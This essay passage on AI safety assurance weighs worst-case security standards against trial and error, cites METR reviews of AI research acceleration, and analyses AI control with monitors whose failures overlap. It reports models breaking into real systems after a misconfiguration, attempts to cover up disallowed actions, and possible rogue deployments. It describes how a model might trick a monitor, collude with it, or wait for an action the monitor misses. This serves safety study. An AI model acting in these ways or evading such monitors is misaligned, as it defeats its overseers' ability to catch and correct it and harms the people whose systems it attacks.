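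### Can anyone meet the standard?

The cryptographer's answer works only if the hard case might have a solution. In a comment on Shlegeris's essay, Steinhardt expected most worst-case assumptions to make a problem impossible. Steinhardt was more hopeful about assumptions based on experiments, and thought many of them might stay true as AI improves to human level.

A well-known theorem in machine learning supports Steinhardt's view. If the labels of unseen inputs could be anything, no learner can predict well in the worst case, because for every world in which it predicts those labels correctly, there is another in which it gets them wrong.

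Christiano replied that this depends on the goal. Good predictions are impossible in the worst case, but low regret is a sensible goal because it compares the learner only with the best policy in a given class. He hoped that "not deliberately murdering its owner" might be a similarly sensible goal for a robot, but said it remained to be seen whether anyone could achieve it. The guarantee for classifiers that may abstain supports his general point, since weakening the goal made a worst-case theorem possible. It doesn't show that avoiding malign failures is a weak enough goal to allow a similar theorem.

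Another commenter defended worst-case assumptions because they are much easier to reason about than realistic ones. A theorist who assumes the worst can ignore every other case and its probability. Steinhardt answered that the best worst-case solution may be easy to find but unacceptably bad. For example, the best worst-case strategy for predicting a sequence chosen by an adversary is to guess at random, which is simple but useless. An *acceptable* worst-case solution is harder to find than an acceptable average-case one. The largest loss is never smaller than the average loss, so any system that passes the worst-case test also passes the average-case test, but many systems pass only the average-case test.

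A researcher can also mix the two by making a few statistical assumptions and assuming the worst about everything else. Steinhardt tried this in earlier work, but the statistical assumptions turned out to be unreasonable and the method was too brittle to use.

Steinhardt also predicted that Redwood's project on preventing injuries in stories could not make a language model fully robust with the techniques then available, or defend it against even a fairly restricted adversary without losing accuracy. Steinhardt still favoured the project because the researchers would learn from trying.

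Later work supports the first part of the prediction, since nobody has made a language model fully robust. The second part looks too pessimistic, at least for narrow tasks. Anthropic's latest classifiers for weapons-related questions stop most attacks while refusing few ordinary requests. However, they guard only against misuse, not against a model that acts against its users.

### What if nobody ever finds out?

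One reader of Christiano's 2017 essay worried that researchers might spend years trying to build a secure system without either succeeding or finding a fundamental obstacle, while ordinary systems might turn out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Most of the work would then have been wasted. The reader also doubted that abstract reasoning could settle what is possible, but was less confident about this because such reasoning had occasionally been very important.

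Rohin Shah has taken a similar position. In an interview with the research group AI Impacts, Shah expressed more confidence than researchers at MIRI, an alignment theory institute, that people will fix problems as they come up, and less confidence that anyone can prove that AI systems are safe.

Christiano had already answered part of this in his essay. He saw no fundamental obstacle and thought people are bad at judging in advance what is impossible. If there is one, he argued, understanding it in detail would help researchers decide how far to weaken their goals and help society build institutions to cope with the limits. That is a good answer if research finds an obstacle, but it helps less in the case the reader described, where research finds neither an obstacle nor a solution.

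So far, events resemble that case. Nobody has met the standard, and the impossibility results rule out only universal methods, or methods that work under particular restrictions. Those results have some of the value Christiano hoped for. For example, because a network's structure could be obfuscated, the Alignment Research Center planned to record it during training instead of trying to recover it afterwards.

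The prediction that ordinary systems will be robust enough is harder to judge. No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, but current systems may be unable to cause one however they behave. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, written for an earlier generation of models, gave lack of ability as the main reason to believe that AI systems posed no catastrophic risk. If that is why the record is good so far, it will not stay good as models improve.

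### Is computer security the wrong model?

Some critics reject the comparison with computer security. A security engineer faces people who look for flaws and profit from exploiting them, whereas gradient descent is not an attacker. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also calls the arguments for deceptive alignment flimsy. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. If training never produces such models, developers do not face their most dangerous adversary and can treat many of the remaining failures as matters of probability.

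Even if this objection is right, outsiders would still plant instructions in documents, and a search for highly rated plans would still find ones the grader had rated highly by mistake. But there would be much less reason to worry about secret triggers, unless someone had planted them deliberately.

Recent evidence makes it harder to assume that the model itself is never an adversary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the first half of 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A plausible motive is much weaker evidence than an observed plot, but it is enough that developers who want to assume a model has good intentions now have to justify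 that assumption.

### Is trial and error too slow?

The case for working from argument instead of trial and error depends partly on how fast AI improves. Christiano expected in 2017 that powerful AI would probably arrive during or after a period of acceleration, and METR has now estimated such an acceleration at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

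The main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check the whole case because, as the assessment discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

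Trial and error works if people can notice a failure, understand it and fix it before the system changes too much. One measure of that change is the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long the tasks take people. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original measurements, and that METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially. If the length still doubles every four months, a safety fix that took six months to develop would arrive when models could do tasks nearly three times as long as when the work began.

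AI could also speed up the search for fixes, but so far it may help less with this than with making models more capable. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety research depends heavily on such judgement, because nobody has an automatic test for whether an argument about security is sound.

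In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) used simple extrapolation to calculate that AI might be fully able to improve itself in less than a year, and saw no clear bottleneck. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) agreed that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but only moderately revised the chance that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet made extra research labour useless, though the shortage could start to matter later.

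Anthropic's response to its 2026 security incidents shows the strengths and limits of trial and error. A misconfiguration had given models in a cybersecurity test access to the internet, and they broke into real systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company improved its containment and monitoring within about a month of reporting the incidents. But it also blamed two alignment problems, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both in earlier documents about its models, but finding them in advance had not been enough to prevent the incidents.

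The other two reasons for the 2017 standard have also gained some support. One was that people looking ahead tend to be too optimistic, which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also suggested to Shlegeris as a reason for worst-case thinking. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But these mistakes were about the pace of research, not about whether a particular alignment method would work.

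The remaining reason was that attackers might one day be able to find jailbreaks with money alone. Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programmes combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026 with an automated system. The company made the comparison itself, and an outside attacker would lack its access and expertise. But if a defender can replace hundreds of skilled people with computing power, a wealthy attacker may eventually be able to as well.

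### What developers rely on in practice

Anthropic's alignment researchers distinguish three grounds for believing that an AI system will not cause a catastrophe:

- It lacks the necessary abilities.
- It has the abilities but is aligned well enough not to use them.
- It could not get past its safeguards even if it tried.

The last of these is called AI control. Developers might restrict what the model can access, have another AI read its inputs and outputs, use probes to monitor its internal activations, and flag unusual behaviour. This approach assumes the model could try to cause harm, but the safeguards only need to handle what that particular model can do. A method that scales in Christiano's sense would also have to work on much more capable models.

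Developers explain in written risk reports why they think such measures are sufficient, and outsiders have started to check the reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) found that a section on automated research in an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a survey of model use with too small a sample and too few distinctions between answers, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

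METR reviewed a later report in November and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A developer can therefore reach a reasonable conclusion about current risk and still miss a sign that its safety argument will soon stop working.

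Developers have also changed what they want from interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team was now focusing on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

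Part of Anthropic's reason was that people may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The company also needs to investigate real cases of misbehaviour, including attempts to cover up disallowed actions. Its new tools already contribute to production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

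This is a sensible response to failures that are already happening, but it does less to rule out failures that nobody has seen. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* argues that small improvements in transparency do not necessarily improve security. A tool that reveals most bad intentions is valuable if the ones it misses are random, but much less so if a model can learn which ones it misses or training can select for them.

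### What layers of safeguards have to assume

Developers often combine several imperfect safeguards in the hope that at least one will catch each failure. Suppose three monitors, A, B and C, each miss 1% of harmful actions. The chance that all three miss the same action is

P(A misses) · P(B misses, given that A did) · P(C misses, given that A and B did).

If three monitors each fail 1% of the time, and do so independently, all three fail together one time in a million. If they share a weakness, the second and third can be far more likely to fail when the earlier ones have.

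| Relation between the monitors' failures | Chance that all three miss |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of each monitor's misses come from a shared weakness | About 1 in 200 |
| An attacker knows the shared weakness and always uses it | Certain |

Each monitor is equally accurate in the top three rows. Even a small overlap makes a complete failure about a hundred times as likely, and adding a fourth monitor with the same weakness would hardly help.

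Failures are likely to overlap when the monitored model is itself the adversary. Anthropic's researchers warn that a monitor's failures may be concentrated in the episodes where the model behaves maliciously. The model might trick the monitor, or the two might collude if they are copies of the same system. The monitor's average miss rate in tests is then weak evidence of its miss rate in those episodes, because a capable model could wait until it finds an action it expects the monitor to miss.

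Developers can reduce the overlap by using safeguards that work in different ways. A probe reads activations, which are harder for a model to control than its words, and a program that blocks network access works without judging the model's intentions. Anthropic's probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes, but this was on recorded attacks, not against attackers trying to defeat both at once. Developers also often have to train probes on invented examples of misbehaviour, which may not resemble real misbehaviour.

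By the 3/n rule, showing through direct testing that the combined monitors fail at most once in a million attacks would take three million attacks with none getting through. A few thousand attacks would give a good estimate of each monitor's 1% failure rate. The much stronger claim about the combination therefore usually rests on an argument that the monitors fail independently.

Nuclear regulators face a similar difficulty. Navaie points out that they require several layers of protection and also require operators to keep auditing the assumptions behind their safety cases. Navaie proposes requiring stricter evidence for a safety claim as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. A measurement of the overlap between safeguards may be enough evidence for an assistant whose mistakes people can notice and undo, but if nobody could undo a failure, developers need an argument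 that neither the model nor an outsider can find a weakness that all the safeguards share.
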